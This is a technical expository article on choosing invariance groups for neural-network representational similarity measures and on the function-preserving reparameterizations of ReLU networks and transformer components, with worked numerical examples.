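# Choosing the invariance group of a representational similarity measure

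## What does it mean to ignore a transformation when comparing representations?

A representational similarity measure is a formula that takes the internal activity of two neural networks on the same inputs and returns a single number for how similar the two are. Each layer of a neural network contains many units, called neurons, and each neuron outputs a number, its activation, for every input. The list of a layer's activations is that layer's representation of the input. Researchers use similarity measures to track changes during training, to study the effect of making networks wider or deeper, and to judge whether a small network trained to imitate a large one has ended up with similar representations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys these uses and the measures themselves. Neuroscientists apply many of the same formulas to brain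 recordings.

Neurons in different networks do not come in matching pairs, which makes their representations hard to compare. Two networks with the same design, trained from different random starting weights, will generally have their neurons in a different order, so subtracting one table of activations from the other gives a large difference even where the networks do the same thing. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) calls such raw distances "typically meaningless".

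Every useful measure ignores some differences, and its result depends on which ones. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. One system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and a second system reverses the proportions. A regression that predicts one system's neurons from the other's rates the two as identical, since each contains both signals. Representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between inputs in the two systems, rates them as very dissimilar, since A dominates the distances in one and B in the other. Both results are valid, and they differ because only representational similarity analysis treats stretching some directions of activation space as a change.

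### Groups, orbits and invariance

A network layer's activations on n inputs form a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per neuron. A second network gives a matrix Y whose rows correspond to the same inputs and whose columns correspond to its own neurons. Most of the transformations at issue multiply the activation matrix on the right, turning X into XA. This replaces each neuron with a weighted sum of the original neurons, while each row still corresponds to the same input.

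A transformation group is a set of reversible changes that includes the inverse of each change and the result of doing any two in a row. For example, the rotations of a plane about a point form a group, but the reflections alone do not, because two reflections in a row make a rotation. Without these conditions, "the same representation" would not be a consistent idea. If a change in the group turns activation matrix X into Y, the group also contains a change that turns Y back into X. If another change in the group turns Y into Z, the group also contains one that turns X into Z. A group therefore sorts all activation matrices of a given size into separate classes. The class that contains X is called the orbit of X, and it consists of every matrix that the group's changes can produce from X.

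A measure s is invariant to a group if

s(XA, YB) = s(X, Y)

for every A and every B in the group. It matters that A and B are separate letters. The plain distance between X and Y stays the same if one rotates both by the same amount, yet it changes if one rotates X alone, so it is not invariant in this sense. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) has the same requirement in its definition: the value must stay constant when the change acts on either argument separately. Some scores pass on one side only. If one fits X as a linear function of Y and reports the share of variance explained, any invertible linear map of Y leaves the result alone, but such a map of X generally does not, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, record in their comparison of measures.

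### The main classes and how they nest

| Class | What it does to X | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | reorders the columns | the unordered set of neuron responses |
| Permutation with positive rescaling | reorders the columns and multiplies each by its own positive number | each neuron's response profile, up to its size |
| Orthogonal | rotates or reflects activation space | all distances from the origin and between inputs, all angles |
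| Isotropic scaling | multiplies everything by one positive number | angles and ratios of distances |
| Translation | adds the same vector to every row | distances between inputs |
| Invertible linear | mixes neurons in any reversible way | the column space |
| Affine | invertible linear map plus translation | which inputs lie on a common line or plane |
| Continuous invertible | bends activation space without tearing or gluing it | which inputs coincide; connectedness and holes |

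Permutations are the smallest of these classes and are contained in both the rescaling class and the orthogonal class, neither of which contains the other. Permutations are orthogonal because reordering the axes preserves every distance. Swapping two axes is a reflection, so *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances* allows reflections, which traditional shape theory excludes.

A measure that ignores permutations can also ignore rotations or the rescaling of individual neurons. These are different extensions, since doubling one neuron is not a rotation and a 45-degree rotation is not a reordering with rescaling. A measure that ignores both must ignore every invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues derive this from the singular value decomposition, which factors any invertible matrix into an orthogonal map, a stretch along the axes, and another orthogonal map. *Scalable and Interpretable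 Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes two indices based on order relations among similarities. Both ignore translation, isotropic scaling and orthogonal maps, so an invertible linear map can change them only through the stretch. A counterexample with unequal stretching shows that the indices are not invariant to all invertible linear maps.

Researchers usually combine isotropic scaling and translation with another class of transformations. Adding translation to the orthogonal maps gives the isometries, adding isotropic scaling to those gives the similarities, and allowing unequal stretching gives the affine group. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, use these three groups to describe how a larger group leaves fewer quantities that one can attribute to the representation itself. Isometries preserve lengths and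 angles, similarities preserve only angles, and affine maps preserve neither. The angles here are those inside a triangle formed by three inputs. Translation changes the angle that two inputs make at the origin, so cosine similarity depends on where one puts the origin. The continuous invertible maps contain all the other classes and preserve very little on a finite sample, because with two or more neurons such a map can carry any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size.

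### What survives each choice

For three of the classes, an object captures exactly what remains after we ignore the transformations. Two matrices of the same size lie in the same orbit if and only if they agree on that object.

A measure that ignores permutations treats a representation as an unordered set of columns, with repeats counted. Each column contains one neuron's responses across the inputs, which neuroscientists call its tuning, so the measure can still detect whether both networks contain a neuron that responds to the same things.

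Orthogonal maps preserve the Gram matrix XXᵀ, the table of inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs. For an orthogonal Q, QQᵀ is the identity, so (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The Gram matrix determines the whole geometry of the inputs, because it contains every length, and the squared distance between inputs i and j is entry (i, i) plus entry (j, j) minus twice entry (i, j). The tuning of individual neurons can't be recovered from it, since many different sets of tuning curves produce the same geometry, as Khosla and Williams (2023) stress in *Soft Matching Distance*. Whether discarding the tuning loses anything of value is an empirical question.

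Ignoring invertible linear maps preserves only a layer's column space, the set of response profiles that a linear readout can produce as a weighted sum of the neurons, with no limit on the weights. It discards how strongly the layer expresses each profile. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and its activations have full rank, the column space contains every possible profile. All such layers therefore fall into one orbit, which is one reason Kornblith and colleagues object to ignoring these maps, a choice that earlier work had defended.

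The set of columns determines the Gram matrix, which is the sum over neurons of each column times its own transpose, and the Gram matrix determines the column space. The column space does not determine the Gram matrix, nor does the Gram matrix determine the set of columns.

### Four measures

The four measures below all first center each neuron by subtracting its mean over the inputs, so they ignore translation. ‖M‖ denotes the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.

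Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA's numerator is written as a comparison of neurons with neurons, and Kornblith and colleagues show that it equals the inner product of the two Gram matrices, each flattened into a vector. CKA is then the cosine of the angle between those vectors. Orthogonal maps leave the Gram matrices unchanged, isotropic scaling cancels in the fraction, and any other linear map generally changes the score.

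Canonical correlation analysis, CCA, looks for the weighted sum of neurons in each network that makes the two sums correlate most, then for the next such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The mean of the squared correlations is

CCA(X, Y) = ‖VᵀU‖² / p,

where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the column spaces of X and Y, and p is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. Only the column spaces enter. For layers of equal width this is linear CKA applied to U and V in place of X and Y, and it illustrates a general recipe in the same paper: orthonormalize the columns first, and any rotation-invariant measure becomes invariant to all invertible linear maps.

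The Procrustes distance finds the best rotation or reflection and reports what remains:

d(X, Y) = min over orthogonal Q of ‖X − YQ‖.

Khosla and Williams's version first divides each matrix by its own norm, so the distance also ignores isotropic scaling. Without that division, the distance depends on the matrices' overall scale. Readers can't tell from the distance's name alone which version a study used.

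The one-to-one matching correlation pairs each neuron of one network with a single neuron of the other and averages the correlations under the best pairing:

m(X, Y) = max over pairings π of (1/N) Σᵢ corr(xᵢ, yπ(i)),

with N the common number of neurons and xᵢ the response profile of neuron i. A correlation does not depend on the size of either profile, so this score ignores positive rescaling of single neurons as well as their order. It does not ignore a change of sign. There is a companion distance that replaces the orthogonal Q in the Procrustes formula by a permutation, and since it does not standardize the neurons one by one, it ignores their order but not their individual scales. Where two layers differ in width, Khosla and Williams allow fractional pairs and call the result soft matching.

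### An example with four inputs

Suppose a layer of two neurons responds to four inputs with (4, 1), (0, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 0). The neurons' mean responses are 2 and 1, so the centered rows are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first neuron separates the first two inputs, and the second separates the other two by half as much. The column space of the centered matrix consists of all response profiles of the form (a, −a, b, −b).

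We can change the layer in a known way and measure the Procrustes distance between the result and the original, with both matrices scaled to norm 1.

| Change | CCA | CKA | Procrustes distance | Matching correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two neurons | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Double the second neuron | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Rotate, then double the second neuron | 1 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
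| Delete the second neuron | 1 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.50 (soft) |

Doubling the second neuron turns the four inputs from a flattened diamond into a square. The squared lengths of the two columns go from 8 and 2 to 8 and 8, so CKA is (8² + 4²) / (√68 · √128) = 80 / 93.3, or about 0.86. Each neuron's activations still correlate perfectly with their original values, so the matching correlation stays at 1.

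The rotation has the opposite effect. It preserves the diamond's shape but turns it relative to the axes, so each new neuron is a blend of the two old ones. The best pairing of old and new neurons has correlations of about 0.89 and 0.45, which average to 0.67. The distances between inputs are unchanged, so CKA and Procrustes show no difference. The rotated layer is therefore closer to the original than the doubled layer is according to CKA, but the doubled layer is closer according to the matching correlation, and both are the same as the original according to CCA.

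### Perfect scores outside the orbit

Invariance alone is a weak property, because a measure that returned 1 for every pair of networks would be invariant to every group in the table. For a perfect score to be meaningful, the measure must also reach it only when some allowed transformation turns one representation into the other.

Linear CKA has this property for its own group. A CKA of 1 requires the two centered Gram matrices to be proportional, and for layers of equal width that happens only if an orthogonal map with isotropic scaling relates the centered activations. The Procrustes distance and the one-to-one matching correlation also have the property. The last row of the table shows a case where CCA lacks it. Deleting a neuron is not reversible, so no group contains that transformation. The CCA score is still 1, because the formula divides by the width of the narrower layer and the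 column space of the remaining neuron lies inside the original one. Between layers of different widths, a CCA of 1 means that one column space contains the other, not that the two are equal.

Semi-matching, a score from the matching family, fails in a more troublesome way. It pairs each neuron in one network with its best match in the other and lets several neurons share a partner. A wide layer can therefore score high against very different networks simply because it offers more partners. Khosla and Williams construct two three-neuron networks, X and Y, that score 0 against each other, yet each scores 1 against a six-neuron network, Z.

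*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) shows when the difference that remains after the best alignment is a proper distance. Such a distance is zero exactly when an allowed alignment maps one representation onto the other, is the same in both directions, and never exceeds the sum of the two networks' distances to a third. These properties hold if the allowed alignments form a group and each preserves distances between representations. Among linear maps, only orthogonal ones meet the second condition. Minimizing ‖X − YA‖ over all invertible A therefore doesn't give a proper distance, because the result depends on which network is transformed to fit the other. The paper instead whitens both representations first, so that every direction has equal variance and no two neurons correlate, and then finds the best rotation. A parameter between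 0 and 1 controls the amount of whitening, with full whitening giving a CCA-like distance and no whitening giving the Procrustes distance.

The group does not determine the measure, even if the measure must treat two representations as identical exactly when a transformation in the group relates them. CKA and the scaled Procrustes distance ignore the same changes but rank the changes in the example differently. Deleting the second neuron is a milder change than doubling it under CKA (similarity 0.97 versus 0.86) but a more severe one under Procrustes (distance 0.46 versus 0.32). The group determines which differences are ignored, and each formula weighs the rest in its own way. CKA also requires a choice of estimator. Muttenthaler and colleagues list three for the quantity inside it and report that switching between them can have a large impact on the score.

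Stitching compares two networks by training a small map rather than applying a fixed formula to two matrices. A researcher uses the map to join the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other and measures the loss of accuracy. The kind of map allowed plays much the same role as the invariance group, though a trained map need not be invertible.

### Klein, Stevens and Goodman

The idea that a group of transformations determines what counts as a property is much older than neural networks. In his 1872 Erlangen programme, Klein defined a geometry as the study of whatever a chosen group of transformations leaves unchanged (*A comparative review of recent researches in geometry*, English translation reissued as Klein, 2008). The group for ordinary school geometry consists of motions, reflections and changes of size, the same transformations that CKA ignores. A larger group, such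 as that of projective geometry, leaves only some of the properties studied in school geometry unchanged.

Klein also noted that properties lost under a larger group reappear as relations between the figure and some fixed configuration. Fixing that configuration has the same effect as restricting the group to the transformations that map the configuration to itself. If the configuration is the set of positive neuron axes, the orthogonal maps that carry it to itself are exactly the permutations. A statement about single neurons is therefore a statement about the geometry of the inputs together with a set of axes, and anyone who makes it needs a reason for including the axes.

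Klein called the choice of group "quite arbitrary", which is true in mathematics, but measurement constrains it. The psychologist S. S. Stevens wrote *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) after a British committee had argued for seven years over whether anyone can measure a sensation. He classified scales by the transformations that leave them valid. A ranking of minerals by hardness stays valid under any order-preserving change of the numbers. A Celsius scale allows only multiplication by a positive constant and a shift of the zero, so a difference of ten degrees is meaningful but "twice as hot" is not. A length scale allows only multiplication by a positive constant. The group depends on what the experimenter can establish, which may be equality, order, equal intervals or equal ratios, and a statistic is appropriate to a scale if it is invariant under that scale's group. Psychologists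 routinely took means of merely ordinal data, often with fruitful results, and Stevens saw no good purpose in outlawing the practice, though he advised caution.

In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of a 1972 essay, the philosopher Nelson Goodman (2020) compares similarity with motion. To say that a thing moves is incomplete until one says relative to what, and to say that two things are similar is incomplete until one says in which respect. But while naming the frame of reference completes a claim about motion, naming the shared property makes the word "similar" superfluous. This is true of a perfect score, since "identical up to rotation" can be replaced by "the two Gram matrices agree". Scores below the maximum also need a weighting of the respects, and Goodman held that such weights depend on who is comparing. At the airport, for example, the pilot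 cares about a suitcase's weight and its owner about its destination. Similarly, CKA and Procrustes disagree about the deleted neuron because they weight differences between representations differently.

Psychologists kept using the notion of similarity. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accept that Goodman's critique is serious, but reply that the process of comparing two things systematically determines the respects that matter. For networks, the measure's formula determines them, whether or not the person who ran it had a particular invariance group in mind.

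A problem arises when the conclusion needs a different group from the one in the formula. Yao and colleagues find this within a single line of work on how language models refuse requests. Its researchers compute one vector from the activations. In one experiment they add the vector at full length, so its length matters. In another they remove only its direction, so its length does not matter. Each experiment is sound under its own assumptions, but the researchers present both results as evidence for a single "refusal direction". Yao and colleagues conclude that the right group depends on the claim being made, whereas Williams and colleagues start by picking a group and then obtain a well-behaved distance for it. Yao and colleagues argue that, unlike Klein, a researcher is not free to pick any group, because a claim about a model has to hold for every set of weights that the architecture makes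 interchangeable.

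## Which changes of internal coordinates leave a network's function unchanged?

A network can compute the same function with many different sets of weights. Suppose a neuron uses the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we double the neuron's incoming weights and its bias (the constant added to its weighted sum) and halve its outgoing weights, its activation doubles on every input, but the next layer receives the same totals as before. This is a function-preserving reparameterization, a change of weights that alters hidden activations but not the network's output on any input.

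Yao and colleagues use such edits to derive the smallest acceptable invariance group. If a quantity computed from a layer's activations differs between two sets of weights that implement the same function, it describes the weights and not the function. A measure meant to describe the function must therefore be invariant to every change of activations that a function-preserving reparameterization can cause at that layer. They also permit larger groups, and consider a claim stronger if it holds under a larger one.

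A stricter position is that a measure should ignore these changes and no others. It also assumes that any change the neighbouring weights could not absorb is a real difference in representation. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) built measures of this kind for ReLU networks in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*.

One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and their geometry is a fact about the actual network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that the fact is about those weights and the procedure that produced them. A researcher making a more general claim has to show that it holds across random seeds and training runs. Training may also favour some of the equivalent weights over others. For example, weight decay penalizes large weights, so it favours some rescalings of a neuron over others. Godfrey and colleagues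 list this among the things their theory leaves out.

### The intertwiner group

For a single input, let the column vector z hold a layer's pre-activations, the weighted sums that enter the activation function σ. The layer's activations are σ(z), with σ applied to each entry separately. An invertible matrix A belongs to what Godfrey and colleagues call the intertwiner group of σ if there is an invertible matrix B such that

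σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

Mixing the neurons by A before the nonlinearity then has the same effect as mixing them by B after it. Setting z to each coordinate vector in turn gives σ(A) = Bσ(I), where I is the identity matrix and σ acts on every entry. If σ(I) is invertible, A therefore determines B, with B = σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹.

Every permutation is in the group for any σ, because applying the same function to every neuron gives the same result before or after reordering them. Now suppose that σ is ReLU and that entry i of Az depends on at least two neurons, z_j and z_k. Entry i of Bσ(z) is a sum of terms that each involve one neuron, so its slope with respect to z_j can depend only on z_j. The slope of entry i of σ(Az) with respect to z_j is a_ij σ′(a_ij z_j + a_ik z_k + …). For ReLU, σ′ is 1 if the sum in brackets is positive and 0 if it is negative, and changing z_k alone can change the sign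 of that sum. The two slopes therefore can't be equal everywhere, so each entry of Az must depend on a single neuron. Since A is invertible, different entries depend on different neurons, so A is a permutation combined with a rescaling of each neuron.

The allowed factors must satisfy ReLU(az) = b·ReLU(z) for every z. If a is positive, max(0, az) = a·max(0, z), so the equation holds with b = a. If a is negative, the equation fails at z = −1, where the left side is positive and the right side is zero. The ReLU group therefore consists of permutations combined with positive rescaling, and B equals A.

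The slope argument works for any nonlinear activation function that is differentiable except at a few points, so only the allowed factors differ between functions. Godfrey and colleagues worked out these factors for several activation functions.

| Activation function | Allowed A, before the nonlinearity | Matching B, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (no nonlinearity) | any invertible linear map | A |
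| ReLU and leaky ReLU | permutation with positive rescaling | A |
| GELU | permutation | A |
| Sigmoid | permutation | A |
| Gaussian bump, exp(−z²/2) | permutation with changes of sign | the permutation without the signs |
| Power, zᵈ with d ≥ 2 | permutation with nonzero rescaling | the permutation, each factor raised to the power d |

Many transformers use GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. It differs from ReLU mainly near zero, so rescaling a GELU neuron almost preserves the function. Godfrey and colleagues measured the mismatch for normally distributed pre-activations and found that it approaches about 0.127 times the rescaling factor when that factor is large. Whether a similarity measure for GELU networks should ignore rescaling therefore depends on whether its invariance group should include approximate symmetries.

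The definition also leaves out changes that involve a constant. Because a sigmoid satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), one can negate a sigmoid neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, then adjust the next layer's biases to compensate. The neuron's activation changes from σ(z) to 1 − σ(z), but the network's output stays the same. A measure that ignores permutation and translation but not sign, such as the matching correlation, would register a difference.

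### How the neighbouring weights compensate

Take a network with one hidden layer,

y = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

and any A in the intertwiner group with its matching B. Replace W₁ by AW₁, b₁ by Ab₁ and W₂ by W₂B⁻¹. The new output is

W₂B⁻¹σ(A(W₁x + b₁)) + b₂ = W₂B⁻¹Bσ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = y.

The pre-activations change from z to Az and the activations from σ(z) to Bσ(z). In a deeper network, we can do this at every hidden layer at once, so that a weight matrix W₂ between two hidden layers becomes A₂W₂B₁⁻¹.

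A change of internal coordinates can leave the network's function unchanged only if the layer that produces the activations can produce the changed ones and the next layer can undo the change. The next step is usually a weight matrix, which can undo any invertible linear map, as Kornblith and colleagues note, because the inverse map can go into that matrix. The layer that produces the activations is far more restricted. If we rotate the activations of two ReLU neurons by 45 degrees, one new coordinate is proportional to the first activation minus the second, so it is negative whenever the second is larger. A ReLU layer can't output negative numbers, so no choice of W₁ and b₁ gives the rotated activations.

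For pre-activations z, the restriction comes from the step after z. The weight matrix that produces z can be changed to apply any invertible linear map to it, but z then passes through the nonlinearity, and for most such maps no later weight matrix can restore the network's original function.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this with a small convolutional image classifier. They trained it for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and then transformed the weights and biases that produce one layer's pre-activations, using either a random permutation with random positive scaling or a random orthogonal matrix. Next, they froze the network up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs to see how much accuracy they could recover. As the algebra predicts, the permutation with scaling reduced accuracy much less than the orthogonal matrix did. The later layers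 only had to learn the inverse of the permutation and scaling, whereas the orthogonal matrix changed which parts of the signal the ReLU cut off.

The next layer's weights can be changed to undo any invertible linear map of its input, but this alone doesn't justify ignoring all such maps on the grounds that they preserve the network's function. The architecture may be unable to produce the transformed activations in the first place.

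### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The layers alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network with one hidden layer that works on each token separately. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. The coordinate changes that preserve the network's function are different for the residual stream, the attention heads and the MLP.

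| Where the researcher reads | Changes that preserve the function |
|---|---|
| MLP hidden layer, GELU | permutation |
| MLP hidden layer, ReLU | permutation with positive rescaling |
| MLP hidden layer, gated | permutation with nonzero rescaling |
| Queries and keys of a head | any invertible linear map, with the matching inverse on the other side |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | rotation and scaling within fixed planes |
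| Values of a head | any invertible linear map |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | orthogonal maps |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | orthogonal maps that keep the all-ones direction |

A plain MLP's activation function determines its symmetry group. Many recent language models instead use a gated MLP, which computes two sets of numbers from the same input, the gate and the up branch. It passes the gate through a nonlinearity and multiplies the result entry by entry with the up branch, which stays linear. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying a hidden unit's up branch by a constant and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by the same constant, with the gate unchanged, preserves the layer's function. The constant can be negative because the up branch is linear. Rescaling is therefore an exact symmetry of these layers, even though their nonlinearity, SiLU,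 is a smooth curve much like GELU.

In general, no change to the weights can rotate a gated hidden layer and preserve the network's function. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that the outgoing matrix could absorb any rotation, but the weights before the hidden layer could not produce it. This is because SiLU acts on each entry separately, and rotating two vectors and then multiplying them entry by entry does not generally give the rotated product.

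An attention head computes a query vector q and a key vector k for each token, and the inner product qᵀk determines how much one token attends to another. If we multiply all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by the inverse of its transpose, the product becomes qᵀΛᵀ(Λᵀ)⁻¹k = qᵀk. We can make both changes by altering the weight matrices that produce the queries and keys. The head also computes value vectors, averages them over tokens, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Averaging is linear, so we can multiply the values by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by including its inverse in the output matrix. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, lists both of these symmetries, along with reordering the heads.

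Most current language models use rotary position encoding, which restricts the coordinate changes that queries and keys allow. It divides the coordinates of a head into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The product becomes qᵀRk, where R depends on the distance between the two tokens. The matrices Λ and (Λᵀ)⁻¹ now cancel only if Λ commutes with R for every distance, which leaves one rotation and one scale factor for each pair. In a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128. The coordinate changes allowed for the values stay the same, because the rotation isn't applied to them.

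Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that for generic weights an attention layer with rotary encoding has no symmetries apart from these, the maps of the values and the reordering of heads. An earlier theorem gave the complete list for attention without rotary encoding. Both results cover only a single attention layer, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete list for a deep model as a whole. This is a problem for the view that a measure should ignore exactly the function-preserving changes, because nobody yet knows whether a whole transformer has others besides those listed.

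The scale factors of different planes can vary independently, so even with rotary encoding the lengths of keys and the angles between them are not properties of the function. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some of the keys a language model has stored for earlier tokens. It chooses them by their cosine similarity to other keys. Two sets of weights with the same function can lead it to discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that the method performs well, only that key geometry explains why. They propose a distance that survives the change of coordinates,

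d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂),

where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries that actually occur. It equals the mean squared change in qᵀk when one key takes the place of the other. The factor that a reparameterization introduces into the keys cancels against the one it introduces into Ω.

### The residual stream and its normalization

Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) describes the usual inference that one could apply any invertible linear map to the stream and adjust all the matrices to keep the network's function unchanged. The normalization step before each reading matrix restricts which maps work.

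RMSNorm, the common choice in recent models, divides the vector h by its root-mean-square size, N(h) = h / √(‖h‖²/d + ε), where d is the width of the stream and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. We set the gains aside for now. If Q is an orthogonal matrix, then ‖Qh‖ = ‖h‖, so the divisor does not change and N(Qh) = QN(h). *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the full set of weight changes. The table of token embeddings E, from which the stream starts, becomes QE, every matrix W that writes to the stream becomes QW, and every matrix W that reads from it becomes WQᵀ. A reading matrix then yields WQᵀQN(h) = WN(h), as before.

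Replacing Q with a matrix that stretches directions unequally would change the lengths of some vectors more than others. The normalization's divisor would then change by a factor that depends on the input, which no fixed matrix can correct. Scaling the whole stream by one positive number leaves the function unchanged, apart from the effect of ε, because the normalization divides that number out.

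The gains obstruct the rotation because they scale individual axes, and a diagonal matrix of gains commutes with every orthogonal Q only if all the gains are equal. But the gains come directly before a reading matrix W, so we can multiply them into W and replace the original gains with 1. This does not change the function, and every orthogonal map is then an allowed change of coordinates.

LayerNorm, the older method, first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, which removes the component of h along the all-ones vector **1**. Applying Q before this step gives the same result as applying it afterward only if Q maps **1** to itself or to −**1**. Q can still rotate or reflect the remaining d − 1 dimensions in any way, so the restriction is slight in a model with thousands of dimensions.

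LayerNorm's restriction on the allowed orthogonal maps is also avoidable. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) expresses LayerNorm as a subtraction of the mean followed by RMSNorm, then gains and offsets. Because the subtraction is linear, it can be folded into the matrices that write to the stream. The resulting RMSNorm model has the same outputs and allows the full set of orthogonal maps. However, *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* shows that the same kind of later fine-tuning can reach different functions in the two models, because anything a layer writes along **1** has no effect in the original model but can affect the converted one.

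Because LayerNorm removes each residual vector's component along **1**, one could change a writing matrix to add an arbitrary, input-dependent amount along **1** without changing the model's output. No rotation describes this change, and it would affect CKA. Subtracting the mean across neurons from each residual vector removes the problem, but the usual centering of each neuron over the inputs does not.

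Developers already rotate the internal coordinates of working language models, which is good evidence that rotation leaves their function unchanged. *SliceGPT* (2024) converts LayerNorm models to RMSNorm, chooses rotations from data, and then shrinks the model by deleting rows and columns of the rotated matrices. Only the deletion changes what the model computes. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a model to remove unusually large activations on single axes, which would otherwise make it hard to run the model with 4-bit numbers. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) continues this line of work, and *GaugeQuant* learns rotations of the values as well.

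Elhage and colleagues tested the invariance by training a transformer with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain, then multiplying all its matrices by a random rotation or that rotation's transpose. The loss, about 3.02 nats, rose on average by much less than it varies between random seeds, so rounding error does not break the symmetry. The trained activations still favoured certain axes, and the researchers suspect the Adam optimizer is the cause.

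SliceGPT uses a different rotation for each block, so it must insert an extra matrix between blocks on the residual path. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix, so the same rotation Q must apply to the whole residual stream. Reparameterizing the model this way therefore rotates any two of its layers together and leaves the distance between their residual vectors unchanged. CKA is also invariant to rotating the two layers separately, which the architecture does not require for comparisons within one model. Comparisons between separately trained models do require this invariance, because each model can be rotated independently.

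### Why one measure cannot follow the architecture everywhere

Linear CKA ignores orthogonal maps, isotropic scaling and translation. This nearly matches the invariances of an RMSNorm residual stream, but translation should not be ignored there, because adding a constant vector to the stream changes the divisor differently for different inputs. The match is poor for the hidden layer of a ReLU network. CKA ignores rotations that no ReLU layer could produce, and it changes when single neurons are rescaled, even though the neighbouring weights can fully compensate for the rescaling. In the four-input example, doubling one neuron lowered CKA to 0.86, and ever larger factors would bring it towards 0.24, although the network's output need not change.

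The obvious remedy is to ignore rotations and single-neuron rescalings together, but as Kornblith and colleagues showed, that means ignoring every invertible linear map. If A = UDV is the singular value decomposition, with U and V orthogonal and D diagonal, a measure s that ignores both kinds of change gives

s(XUDV, Y) = s(XUD, Y) = s(XU, Y) = s(X, Y).

The steps remove the rotation V, then the rescaling D of the neurons of XU, then the rotation U. This result applies to anyone who wants a single score for both the residual stream and the ReLU hidden layers of a transformer.

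The alternative is a separate measure for each kind of layer. Godfrey and colleagues propose two for ReLU layers. The first divides each neuron's column by its norm and finds the permutation that brings the two matrices closest together. With centered columns, this is a rescaled form of the one-to-one matching correlation. The second is a variant of CKA that also normalizes the columns. In standard CKA, the inner product between two inputs is a sum over neurons, and the variant replaces that sum with its largest term. Reordering the neurons leaves this maximum unchanged, but rotating them generally changes it. Two layers that differ only by a permutation and positive rescaling of their neurons score 1 on both measures. Godfrey and colleagues show that a score of 1 implies this relationship only for the first measure, so a score of 1 on the CKA variant is weaker evidence of it.

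Dividing each neuron's activations by their norm or standard deviation is also routine before many other analyses. This makes the result independent of the neurons' scales but dependent on the choice of axes, because standardizing rotated data does not give the same matrix as rotating standardized data.

### A statistic that changed while the function did not

Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, measured how much an overlooked dependence on the axes can matter. The statistic was the number of principal components (directions of greatest variance) that stand out from chance in a set of activations, rather than a similarity score between networks. Parallel analysis, a standard way to count these components, shuffles each neuron's column separately, which destroys the correlations between neurons. It then keeps the leading components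 whose variance exceeds the 95th percentile in the shuffled copies.

Rotating the activations does not change the variances of the real components, but it can change those of the shuffled copies, which depend on how variance is spread over single neurons. Suppose all the variance lies along one direction. If that direction is a neuron's axis, shuffling that neuron's column does not change its variance, so the shuffled copy has an equally large component and the count is zero. If the direction is a mixture of three neurons, shuffling breaks the correlation between them and the copy's largest component is smaller. Karasan proves that for one such mixture the count becomes one, given at least 40 inputs.

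Karasan's experiments used five language models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, four with RMSNorm and one with LayerNorm, and three question-answering datasets. Each question had one text with the evidence for its answer and a matched text without it. The scoring procedure selected components of a text's activations by parallel analysis, measured how much of the answer's representation lay within them, and classified the text as containing the evidence if the score exceeded a threshold. Karasan then rotated each model in five ways that its normalization permits. In the verification tests, the models' chosen output tokens stayed the same and the log-probabilities changed by less than 0.0001.

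Across the 75 combinations of model, dataset and rotation, the component count changed for a median of 79% of texts, and the classification changed for a median of 26%. The typical count was 39, and counts usually moved by only a few components, but this was enough to change many classifications. Karasan set the threshold on the original model and did not adjust it after the rotation, so some of these changes may come from a general shift in the scores. The order of the two texts for a given question, which does not depend on the threshold, reversed in a median of 10% of cases.

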